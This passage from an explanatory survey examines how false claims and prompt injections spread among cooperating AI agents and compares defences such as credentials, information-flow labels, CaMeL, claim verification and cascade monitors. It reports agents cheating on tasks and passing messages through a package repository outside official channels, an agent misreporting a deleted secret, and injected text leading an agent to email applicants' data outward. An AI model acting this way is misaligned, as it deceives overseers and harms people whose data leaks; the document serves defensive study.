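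The 98% figure is not a reliable estimate for other systems. The researchers tested one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name, and adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half of the time. An agent that close to an even split is the easiest to influence, and the messages might have barely affected one with a stronger tendency either way. Check Point also sells software for controlling agents, which Laurmaa's article recommends. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, which partly answers the objection that the teammates were artificial.

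In both the experiment and the Hugging Face incident, agents had a task they couldn't complete within the rules and a channel to other agents. But the agents on OpenAI's board had mostly been trying to cheat before the attack began, so few of them can have seen law-abiding peers change their minds. Direct pressure also seems to have worked at least once in the incident. An agent had promised to run an experiment that could ruin its own task, then hesitated. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent's reasoning suggests it gave in. It already believed it had little chance of passing, so it had less to lose than the agent in Check Point's test.

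### Agents left running together

*Agents of Chaos* reports on influence between agents in a less controlled setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access, and talked with people and with one another on the chat service Discord. The study collects examples of what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does.

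In one case, an agent called Ash agreed to keep a made-up password secret for a researcher who wasn't its owner. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its own mail software and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. The next day, its owner asked it to summarise and post about the incident, and Ash published an account on Moltbook, the social platform for agents.

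An agent outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, presumably because it had read the post. In fact, the researcher had given Ash the password. The outside agent had turned another agent's questionable account, which it had no way to check, into a false accusation. Nobody had planned this, and the damage was slight, but an agent that used such a list to decide whom to trust would have relied on the accusation.

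The researchers also tried to draw agents into endless loops, for example by having them relay each other's messages. One exchange between agents ran for at least nine days. No single message has to be harmful or even wrong. Each reply gives the other agent something to answer, and the exchange uses more and more computing time until somebody ends it. A time limit on each reply would not help, because every reply can be short.

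These agents otherwise showed little initiative. People prompted most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may explain part of this. OpenAI's research model, by contrast, had been trained to persist and kept going for days on tasks it could not solve. Giving agents a shared channel therefore doesn't by itself lead to anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

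The channel can also help agents resist. The six agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. But requests for their configuration files failed. *Agents of Chaos* lists this case under coordination between agents on suspicious requests.

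## Limits on permissions and information flow set in advance

An agent that refuses a suspicious request protects the others only if it recognises the request as suspicious. Some defences instead assume that an agent will sooner or later be fooled, and limit what can happen next. The argument for them has three premises:

1. Every route from untrusted input to a harmful action passes through a check.
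2. The check does not depend on a model's judgement.
3. The check has a reliable record of where the request came from and what it is for.

If all three hold, a fooled agent can do only what the rules allow for that purpose. The protection this gives depends on the rules. For example, if they let the mailer write to customers about delivery costs, it can still send them a wrong price.

The first premise fails when somebody overlooks a route, such as the company assistant's shared memory.

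A model can make mistakes when it writes the rules. In *Maris*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate two plain-language privacy rules into formal ones, ten times each. All 20 versions caught the violations in a small test, but one had a quotation-mark error and would have blocked legitimate work. Such mistakes are less worrying if the model writes the rules before any agent reads outside text, because an outsider then can't influence the rules.

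For the third premise, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give an example in which every component works correctly. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records the content and the recipient, but the credential it issues, the digital proof of permission, covers sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would accept a message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is, in simplified form,

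Effects(credential) ⊆ Effects(approval)

Everything the credential makes possible must be something the user approved.

### Permissions that fit the task

Least privilege means that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For the delivery-cost letters, ordinary software could issue a separate credential to each worker when the sales manager makes the request. The analyst's credential would allow only queries for customers who receive parcels over 20 kilograms. The coder's would allow a program to run on those records without network access, and the mailer's would allow one letter to each customer on the list. Each service would check the credential at every call, and all the credentials would expire when the task ended.

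The software can't list the 214 addresses at the start because the analyst hasn't found them yet. Zhou and Zhang identify the general difficulty that users grant authority before the agent has a complete plan. The mailer's credential could instead refer to the result of the approved query. But if the orchestrator chose the recipients after reading the reader's report, text on the carrier's page could influence the choice.

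Credentials that expire reduce the risk from repeated exposure. In the earlier example, where the reader visits a hostile page on 20 days, the chance of at least one unwanted email falls from 92% to 12% if the mailer holds a credential on only one of those days. This assumes that no planted instruction stays in the shared memory until the mailer can act on it.

It is also safer if the agent never holds the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme in which a custodian program keeps the credential, checks that the user approved a particular operation, and carries it out itself.

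Zhou and Zhang recommend first looking for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions already granted, and asking for more only if there is none. In the company assistant, the database could multiply each customer's costs by the new rate as part of the query. The task would then not need the coder, and the chance that the attacker's code runs would drop from 10% to zero.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a crude form of least privilege called Tool Filter. They ran a single GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Before each task, the model removed the tools it judged unnecessary. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The filter relies on the model's judgement, but the model makes that judgement before the agent reads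 any outside text. The filter can only remove whole tools, so an agent that needs email for a task can still write to anybody. Credentials limited to certain recipients should stop some of the remaining attacks.

### Walls between agents

Isolation keeps agents, their tools and their stored data apart, so that one can affect another only through a defined connection. In the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (July 2026), Jing, Hu and colleagues identify five boundaries where this matters: between an agent and its user, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents, and the outside environment. They imagine a contract for each connection that sets which trust, authority, abilities and stored data may cross it. A message that crosses a boundary violates isolation only if it carries more than the contract allows, for example when a worker's report changes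 the orchestrator's permissions.

In the company assistant, each agent would run in its own sandbox with its own credential, and the shared memory would be split into compartments. The reader could write the new rate to one compartment but couldn't open the customer list in another. The mailer could read only the finished letters.

A sandbox can't distinguish good uses of a permitted connection from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make an agent send confidential data in a plausible message. Isolation therefore works best for blocking connections that a task doesn't need. Where agents must communicate, another check has to cover what they send.

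It remains uncertain how much isolating agents from one another reduces attacks in practice. Jing and colleagues find that benchmarks for attacks through the user or the environment are relatively mature, but that work on isolation between agents and on failures that cross several boundaries is less systematic. They recommend that tests of cascading failures record which boundary failed first, which failed later, and what damage resulted.

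### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them whenever software combines or transforms the data. In FIDES, a single-agent system built by Costa and colleagues, each label records whether the data are trusted and who may read them. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If people A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

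FIDES handles a tool's result in these steps:

1. Software labels the result. A public web page is untrusted and anybody may read it, whereas a company record may be trusted but confidential.
2. If adding untrusted text would make the agent's context untrusted, the software stores the text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can use that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the contents.
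4. If the task requires somebody to read the text, a second model without tools does so. The software can restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the policy. The policy can require that only trusted text influenced the choice of a consequential action, and that every recipient may read the data.

In the company assistant, the carrier's page would stay in a variable, and the second model would return a number, which can't contain an instruction for the orchestrator to query the database. The policy could let the number appear in letters while requiring that the choice of recipients come from a trusted source.

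Costa and colleagues ran these tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack:

| Single agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Labels and policy, nothing hidden | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The protection is impressive, but FIDES completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Averaged over the four environments, completion fell from 84% to 50%. About 24 of those 34 points come from the added work of handling hidden variables, since FIDES completed only 61% of tasks even with the policy switched off. (The paper's introduction puts this loss at 6.3%, which doesn't match its GPT-4o results and may refer to another model.) OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables better and raised completion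 on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which such a policy forbids. Even a better model can't complete those tasks unless somebody relaxes the rule.

The zero in the table covers only attacks that break the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting them by hand. They had also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack by design. A company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where the next attack will appear.

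Even with correct labels, hostile text can still influence the second model and make its summary misleading. Restricted answers can also do damage. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer carries almost no information, but it decides whether confidential data leave the organisation. The check must therefore also cover who has the authority to answer.

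### CaMeL in a group of agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates commands from data more strictly. A planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the environment, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. Software runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks each tool call against a policy. Untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

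CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents is safe if every agent uses CaMeL. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

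The orchestrator and the database agent treated the planted text as untrusted and kept it from their planning models, so it didn't change their plans. But the orchestrator's program put the summary containing that text into its message to the notification agent, which trusted the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent then planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

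Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and propose a protocol named multi-CaMeL to solve it. When one agent calls another, the protocol sends trusted instructions through one channel and values from outside sources through a second. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In the company assistant, the mailer would receive an instruction to send each customer a new cost, and would receive the costs themselves as data.

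They compared the arrangements on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for hierarchies of agents, with five models of different families and abilities:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The small gap between these rates probably reflects which attacks the benchmark contains, so it is weak evidence that protecting each agent separately is almost sufficient. The job-applicant case shows that an attack aimed at the handover can work. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue formally that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, protecting each agent separately can't secure a hierarchy if one of its tools returns untrusted results. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

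They ran CaMeL without any policy on the data passed to tools, to test only whether attackers could change the sequence of actions. The zero therefore doesn't cover attacks that corrupt a value within the plan, such as the carrier's rate, without changing the sequence of actions.

### Rules on messages between agents

Maris monitors messages between agents as well as tool calls. Each agent may send only certain types of message, with defined fields such as a patient's name or phone number. Maris checks every message against formal rules, then delivers it, blocks it or masks particular fields. A rule can depend on earlier events, for example by forbidding a hospital agent to contact patients unless another agent has queried their records within the past hour.

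Cui and colleagues tested Maris in multi-agent systems for hospital outreach and travel booking, with 20 tasks for each system. The systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, and one agent was compromised. In some runs, that agent only recorded the messages it received. In others, it also sent injected requests for private data.

| System and attack | Policy violations without Maris | With Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
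|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital, recording only | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital, with injected requests | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel, recording only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel, with injected requests | 100% | 0% | 100% |

FIDES lost many more tasks than Maris largely because the agents had different work to do in each test. In Maris's hospital system, the agent that chose the medical criteria saw patients' phone numbers only because a group chat showed every message to everyone. It didn't need the numbers, so masking them did not interfere with its work. The agents in AgentDojo often needed the untrusted text to do their work. A company would probably see results like those of Maris when it removes data its agents don't need, and lose more tasks when it restricts data they do need.

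Maris also lengthened response times by about 5% on average, and by 9.3% in the travel system, where agents exchanged the most messages. Cui and colleagues wrote the privacy rules for each system themselves, so the results don't show how well another team's rules would fit its own system.

For the company assistant, a Maris rule could mask customer names in anything the reader receives. Another could block email to any address that the analyst's query didn't return.

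### Fixed handovers

A system can also fix in advance which agent may hand over to which. This adapts an older idea, control-flow integrity, which confines a program to paths its designers have permitted. ControlValve applies the idea to groups of agents by checking each handover during the run against a set of permitted ones.

If a sales manager only wants to know the carrier's new rate, the permitted sequence of agents might be orchestrator, reader, orchestrator. A request for the coder in the reader's report would then have no effect, even if the orchestrator found it convincing. Leaving code-running agents out of the sequence would also have prevented the web-page attacks of Triedman and colleagues from running malicious code.

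Fixed handovers help less with the delivery-cost letters because those need all four workers. They can stop the orchestrator from calling the analyst a second time, but not from putting a bad request into the one planned call. Fixed sequences also make it harder for an orchestrator to adapt when a step fails. A developer has to add alternative routes beforehand, and an attacker can use each of them too.

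A small experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues gives some evidence for fixing the sequence of actions within each agent, though not between agents. They repeated an attack in which public text leads a database agent to open a private database. With CaMeL in every agent, again running on GPT-5.2, the attack failed in all five trials and ordinary queries remained 100% accurate. With only five trials, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45%. The stronger reason to expect protection is that the planning model never saw the public text.

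### Signed delegation

A check can use the purpose of a request only if that purpose is passed on intact at every handover. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user in another, covers the first step from a person to an agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that its designers never meant it to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. *HDP* (2026) explains that an agent further down the chain has no standard way to verify that a person authorised an action, so it can't distinguish a real delegated instruction from an injected one.

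Signed delegation records address this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a credential that contains the agent's identity, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and a cryptographic signature. Anyone who later alters the record makes the signature invalid. When an agent delegates part of the task, it adds a signed entry that may narrow the permissions but not widen them:

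*P*(receiver) ⊆ *P*(sender)

Goswami's Agentic JWT design follows this approach by tying an authorisation to the user's intent and the action's place in the workflow, according to Yang and colleagues. In the company assistant, the sales manager's signature would cover letters to affected customers about delivery costs. The mail service could detect that a request to send the carrier a customer list falls outside that purpose, even though it came from the orchestrator.

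The standards are still in development. *AIP* (2026) lists Agentic JWT among four drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in early 2026, each covering only part of the problem. Its survey found no implemented protocol that combined chained permissions, records of completed work and support for the main agent protocols. These proposals describe how to pass authority between agents safely, but don't yet show how many attacks this prevents.

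A valid chain also doesn't stop several agents from together exceeding a limit they share. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to make one purchase. The agent delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. The same can happen when an agent repeats a purchase after a timeout without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The services need a shared record of what the task has already used, and must reserve the remaining amount before each action.

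Signatures don't show whether the signed content is true. The reader can correctly sign a note that says 18%.

### The company assistant with one limit at a time

To compare the limits, suppose the reader is compromised and each limit works as designed. We use the same invented probabilities as earlier, including the 10% chance that the mailer acts directly on the reader's note in the shared memory.

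| Limit | What the reader's influence can reach | Unwanted query | Attacker's code runs | Email to an outsider |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | All four tools | 27% | 10% | 16% |
| Task-bound credentials | All four tools, restricted to this task | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Separate memories | All four tools, through the orchestrator | 27% | 10% | 12% |
| Labels with a policy | The browser and the figures in the letters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
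| Fixed handovers | All four tools, in the planned order | At most 27% | At most 10% | At most 16% |

With task-bound credentials, the attacker's code runs just as often, but it can use only the current task's records and has no network access. Signed delegation gives the same results if every service enforces the limits in the delegation record. If the services only store that record, the result is the same as with no limits.

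None of these limits stops the wrong price. The label policy could require that prices come from a trusted source, but that would block every letter, because the correct 8% comes from the same outside page as the false 18%. A person could compare the figure with the carrier's page and mark it as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. All 214 letters would then depend on one human check of one number, which seems a reasonable trade-off for getting them right.

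Separate memories look weak in the table because the table omits another route for leaking data. The reader agent has a browser and can open the customer list in the shared memory, so it could send the list outside the company without another database query or any email. Restricting the mailer's recipients would not prevent this, but denying the reader agent access to the list would. A label policy that covers web requests as well as email would also prevent it.

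### Blocking one step does not close every route

Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their survey of defences, writing that "local protection does not imply path closure." An attack may enter a system in one way, persist in another and gain authority in a third. Blocking one of these steps protects the system only if no other route leads to the same harm. They therefore ask what a defence can observe, where it can intervene and which components it must trust. Maris, for instance, depends on the relevant messages and tool calls passing through its monitors.

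Shared services are easy to leave out of such an analysis because their designers didn't intend them to carry messages. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's runs had no official links between them, so a monitor on such links would have missed the messages that the agents passed through the package repository. A check of credentials alone would have let the agents write to the first message board, because they used a login that OpenAI had given them.

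## Checking and blocking messages while the agents work

None of the limits set in advance stops a wrong delivery price, because the reader agent has to send the price to the mailer agent before any letters can go out. A check that runs while the agents work can examine the message containing the price and block it. Such a check usually relies on a model's judgement, so it will miss some faults and block some good messages. It also has to act before the mailer sends the letters.

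### False claims that look official

In tests by Xie and colleagues, false messages with no special framing rarely reached the final product. They then presented false claims either as company policy or as an urgent fix for a security problem that didn't exist. They ran each version 60 times for every combination of six frameworks and three kinds of task: data analysis, multi-step calculation and general knowledge.

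In five of the six frameworks, the packaged claim ended up in the final product in 77% to 100% of runs across all tasks. In CrewAI, the range was 32% to 52%. The plain claim's highest rate was 47%, for MetaGPT on calculation problems. There, the rate rose to 95% when the claim was packaged as a security fix and 100% when it was packaged as a policy. The packaging gives the next agent a reason to accept the claim without checking it, but adds no evidence that the claim is true.

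LangGraph and CrewAI have the same star pattern, so Xie and colleagues suggest that the gap between them comes from how each routes messages and coordinates the work.

### A layer that checks each claim

To counter these attacks, the researchers built a layer of software that sits between the agents and intercepts every outgoing message. It leaves the links between agents as they are and treats every new claim as untrusted. It handles a message in five steps:

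1. **Split.** A language model divides the message into the smallest claims that can be true or false by themselves.
2. **Compare.** A smaller model compares each claim with the claims that the layer has already confirmed. The layer keeps these in a "lineage graph", which records where each claim came from, when it appeared and which other claims support or contradict it.
3. **Label.** A claim is green if it follows from confirmed claims, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither is the case.
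4. **Verify.** The layer can look for outside evidence on a yellow claim and have a language model judge it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. **Release or return.** If any claim is red, the layer holds the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Otherwise the message goes on, with a warning attached to any claim that is still yellow.

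The layer has three modes, which differ in the fourth step. Speed mode verifies no yellow claims, Balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents such as a coordinator, and Strict mode verifies all of them.

In the company assistant, the layer would first mark the reader's misread 18% as yellow because it has no confirmed rate to compare it with. Speed mode would pass the figure on with a warning. Balanced mode would probably do the same at first, then verify the figure when the orchestrator repeated it. Strict mode would verify it at once and catch the mistake if the verifier opened the carrier's page and read the table correctly. If an attacker had changed the table, the same check would confirm the false rate.

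An unverified claim can't become confirmed just because other agents repeat it. This should prevent the false corroboration described earlier, in which several texts agree on 18% because they all come from one note. But the layer works on messages, and the coder takes the rate from shared memory, so a developer would have to send memory entries through the layer as well.

The researchers designed the layer to lower *β*, the chance in the spreading model that an agent adopts a claim, and to raise *δ*, the chance that it drops one. In LangGraph, the fitted *β* fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in Speed mode and 0.04 in Strict mode, and in AutoGen it fell from 0.26 to 0.05 in both modes. The fitted *δ* also fell, to zero in all four cases, so the results don't show that the layer speeds up correction. They also don't show that it stops agents from correcting themselves, since there is little to correct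 when few agents hold the claim.

### How well the layer worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with 120 runs for each combination of framework, defence and type of attack. They compared it with three alternatives. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail, a guardrail, checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A routing guard modelled on ControlValve checks which agent hands over to which.

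The first three result columns below come from the paper and average over plain and packaged claims. The last column averages the paper's results for packaged claims only.

| Defence | Avoided infection | Usable and uninfected | Tokens per safe run | Avoided infection, packaged claims only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 6% |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 86% |
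| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 90% |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 93% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 69% |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 68% |

The 32% is the rate with self-reflection, not the rate without any defence. It overstates how well self-reflection works, because a third of the runs used plain claims, which mostly fail anyway. In a separate test that removed parts of the layer, the undefended system avoided infection in only 2.2% of runs.

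Some individual results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, Speed mode avoided infection in only 58.3% of runs when claims were presented as policy. When claims were presented as security fixes, all three modes avoided infection in exactly 76.7% of runs there, so the additional verification made no difference. Perhaps the same tasks failed each time.

AGrail and the routing guard prevented many infections by stopping the agents' work. On packaged claims, they left a usable, uninfected product in only 1% to 2% of runs. The test was somewhat unfair to both tools, because the false claim travelled along routes that a routing guard allows, and the researchers had adapted both tools to this setting themselves. Still, as with CAMEL's results in ACIArena, a low infection rate can mean that the agents completed little work.

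With parts of the layer removed, Strict mode avoided infection less often: in 40% of runs without splitting messages into claims, 14.4% without screening and verification, and 3.1% without blocking. The rate without blocking was almost the same as with no defence, but that version used nearly five times as many tokens. Detecting false claims therefore gave almost no protection unless the layer also blocked the messages containing them.

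The results may depend heavily on the information the layer started with. Speed mode never looks anything up, so it can block only claims that contradict something already confirmed. Its 89% suggests that the confirmed claims contradicted most of the planted ones from the start. Xie and colleagues also built the knowledge base for the verification step, using tasks with known answers. A company rarely has correct answers to the questions it gives its agents, so many more claims would probably stay yellow.

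The evidence for the small comparison model is thin too. It wrongly passed 2.3% of unsupported claims as green, but the reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, with one wrongly passed.

Even with better verification, checking claims one at a time can also miss cases where true claims lead agents to a false conclusion, because the layer could label every claim green. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a series of true reports misled a group of agents in this way.

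### Detectors based on patterns in the traffic

Some detectors look for agents whose messages stand out, without checking whether their claims are true. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the agents as a graph. A text model turns each agent's statements and the messages on each link into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. A graph neural network, which combines the data at each point of a graph with data from its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. After every round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so in the next round they can still read messages but can't influence other agents.

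The network learns from conversations in which the researchers know who the attackers are. Its protection varied widely between models. It cut the success rate of tool attacks after three rounds from 37% to 3% in chains of GPT-4o-mini agents, but only from 70% to 61% with Llama-3.1-70B.

An agent that an attacker has persuaded can keep persuading others after the attacker is gone. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attackers act for one round, then compared dealing with the attackers alone to dealing with both the attackers and the infected agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools when they dealt with the attackers alone.

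INFA-Guard therefore estimates two probabilities for each agent, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of an agent that looks healthy, and has a language model remove the harmful content from the replies of infected ones. These are the shares of GPT-4o-mini agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after three rounds:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
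|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading answers, common-sense questions | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Misleading answers, general knowledge | 41% | 18% | 15% |
| Misleading answers, mathematics | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Malicious tools | 68% | 13% | 2% |
| Poisoned memory | 38% | 18% | 6% |

INFA-Guard increased token use by only 7% to 9%. Without retraining, it also cut the share of agents behaving badly after three rounds from 21% to about 9% in groups of 20, and from 17% to about 9% in groups of 50, compared with having no defence.

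Zhou and colleagues also tried adding an inspector, an agent that reviews all messages, which Huang and colleagues had used to repair faulty teamwork. How much it helped depended on the model. On the common-sense questions, it cut the share of bad answers from 59% to 27% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79% to 76% with Qwen3-235B.

INFA-Guard uses the rule that infection comes from a direct neighbour. If it flags an agent as suspect but none of that agent's neighbours, it either removes the flag or flags one of the neighbours too. The rule holds when agents influence one another only through messages. But in the company assistant, the coder can pick up a false rate from the shared memory even if the orchestrator, its only neighbour, has never repeated it. INFA-Guard might then remove the flag from the coder or flag the orchestrator, unless the graph includes the memory as a link.

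Both detectors need at least one round of messages before they can act, and an agent may already have used a tool by then. Yang and colleagues describe SAIGuard, which predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can stop the message before delivery.

### Following influence through several channels

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, track four channels at once: messages, shared memory, tools and execution, which covers signs such as delays, errors and token use. For every pair of agents and every channel, CASPIAN estimates the influence of agent *i* on agent *j* as

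*a*ᵢⱼ = *I*(*u*ᵢ ; *v*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ)

*u*ᵢ is what agent *i* has just done in that channel, *v*ⱼ is what agent *j* is doing now, and *h*ⱼ is a summary of agent *j*'s past. The formula measures how much *u*ᵢ helps to predict *v*ⱼ once *h*ⱼ is known. The reader's influence is low when the coder writes the kind of program it always writes, because the coder's own past explains that behaviour, and high when the coder does something new right after reading the reader's note. This influence is a form of prediction, although Venkatesh and colleagues call it causal. Only an experiment that removed the note could show that the note was responsible.

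CASPIAN combines the channels into one matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. These measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence flows through the group. The quantity

*g* = 1 − *λ*₂/*λ*₁

is the spectral gap. It is close to 1 when one pattern dominates and close to 0 when the two are equally strong. In normal work, influence may rise for a while, but the gap stays wide. In a cascade, influence grows and the gap narrows.

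Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are 2.0 and 0.5 in one turn, and 2.4 and 1.8 in the next. Their sum has risen from 2.5 to 4.2 and the gap *g* has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.25, so CASPIAN starts to watch the group. It can raise the alarm immediately if a strong enough path runs through the group and either the change passes a test for an abrupt shift or influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits 1/*g* turns, here four, and raises the alarm if the warning signs persist for at least half of them.

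The test for an abrupt shift almost always passes when the gap narrows at all. It divides the rise in *λ*₂/*λ*₁ by the previous value of that ratio and checks whether the result is larger than the narrowing of the gap. The rise equals the narrowing, and the previous ratio is almost always below 1, so dividing by it gives a larger number. In practice, an immediate alarm therefore depends on the warning signs and the path.

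The researchers ran 727 scenarios from TAMAS and ACIArena in four frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4, which gave 2,908 traces. They also ran several rival detectors themselves, among them BlindGuard, a graph-based detector meant for attacks that nobody has seen before. The results for AutoGen were:

| Detector | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---:|---:|
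| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for single messages | 28% | 20% |
| Language model judging the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| G-Safeguard | 62% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

The advantage seems to come largely from the additional channels. Averaged over all settings, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate with all four channels, but only 61% with messages alone. This supports the earlier point that a monitor on message routes misses influence through shared state. CASPIAN also added less than 1% to the running time.

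The monitor only raises an alarm, so a person or another system has to intervene. It correctly identified the agent where the cascade started in 73% to 86% of cases, so an operator who disconnected the agent it identified would sometimes remove a healthy one. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the monitoring.

### False alarms and delay

Most runs in a working company are not under attack, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose attackers interfere with 10 of 10,000 runs. A detector with CASPIAN's rates in AutoGen would catch about nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms in the rest. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. If every alarm stopped the run, the company would lose one normal run in 20.

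The two columns of the table also use different alarm settings. The detection rate at 5% false alarms is based on scoring each whole run by its strongest sign of spread at any point. The five-turn figure comes from CASPIAN's live alarm, which has its own fixed rules. An operator therefore can't assume that the live alarm would catch 79% of attacks within five turns while raising false alarms in only 5% of normal runs.

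Even five turns may be too slow. In the company assistant, the reader, the analyst, the coder and the mailer each have one main turn, so the mailer could send the letters before the alarm. Xie and colleagues measured how much polluted material builds up before a correction. The agents had produced one round of it when the researchers intervened at the second message step, and 3.9 rounds by the sixth. Later agents had built on this material, so a late correction has to contradict all of it.

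A fast but slightly unreliable alarm can still be useful if the response is mild. If the alarm is false, holding the mailer's letters for ten minutes while a slower check runs does little harm, but disconnecting an agent in the middle of a job may do more.

### Voting

Another way to block a faulty result is to let several agents decide and act only on what the group agrees on. Classical research on distributed computing gives a limit for this. If up to *f* of *n* members may be faulty, and faulty members can stay silent or tell different members different things, agreement is guaranteed only if

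*f* < *n*/3

A group of *n* members, up to *f* of them faulty, can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty members may never answer. If the silent members are honest but slow, up to *f* of the replies received may be faulty. That leaves as few as *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which have to outnumber the *f* faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

Yang and colleagues give the example of seven agents, three of them malicious. If only two were malicious, the group could wait for five replies, at least three of them honest. With three, it can wait for only four, and just one of those may be honest. If all seven votes arrive and the four honest agents agree, they still win four to three, but a mistake by any one of them would change the result.

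In the company assistant, three agents vote on the figures, so a single compromised agent voids the guarantee. With a fourth voter, the guarantee would hold even if one agent were compromised.

The limit applies to the number of faulty agents, regardless of the cause, and agents that share a model can fail together. Suppose each of seven agents is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in only about 0.3% of votes. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of votes, which is no better than using one agent.

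The undefended runs of Zhou and colleagues show how little a vote may add. The attackers spread misleading answers among agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Questions | Average share of agents that were right | Votes with a right majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common sense | 41% | 42% |
| General knowledge | 59% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 82% | 82% |

If seven agents were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Here the majority did no better than the average agent, so the agents must have tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. One likely reason is that they shared a model. They had also exchanged messages for three rounds before voting, and some questions were probably hard for all of them.

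As Yang and colleagues point out, a fraction such as one third also means little if agents can create new agents during a run. A compromised agent that creates three helpers could turn one faulty vote into four, unless the system has rules about who may vote.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an activity once it passes a set limit, such as a number of retries, messages or emails. It doesn't have to judge whether a claim is true, so it can work even when every agent and checker is mistaken. If the company assistant's email tool paused after 20 emails, a wrong price would reach 20 customers instead of 214 before somebody had to look at it. A limit on total messages would have ended the nine-day exchange between agents in *Agents of Chaos* early.

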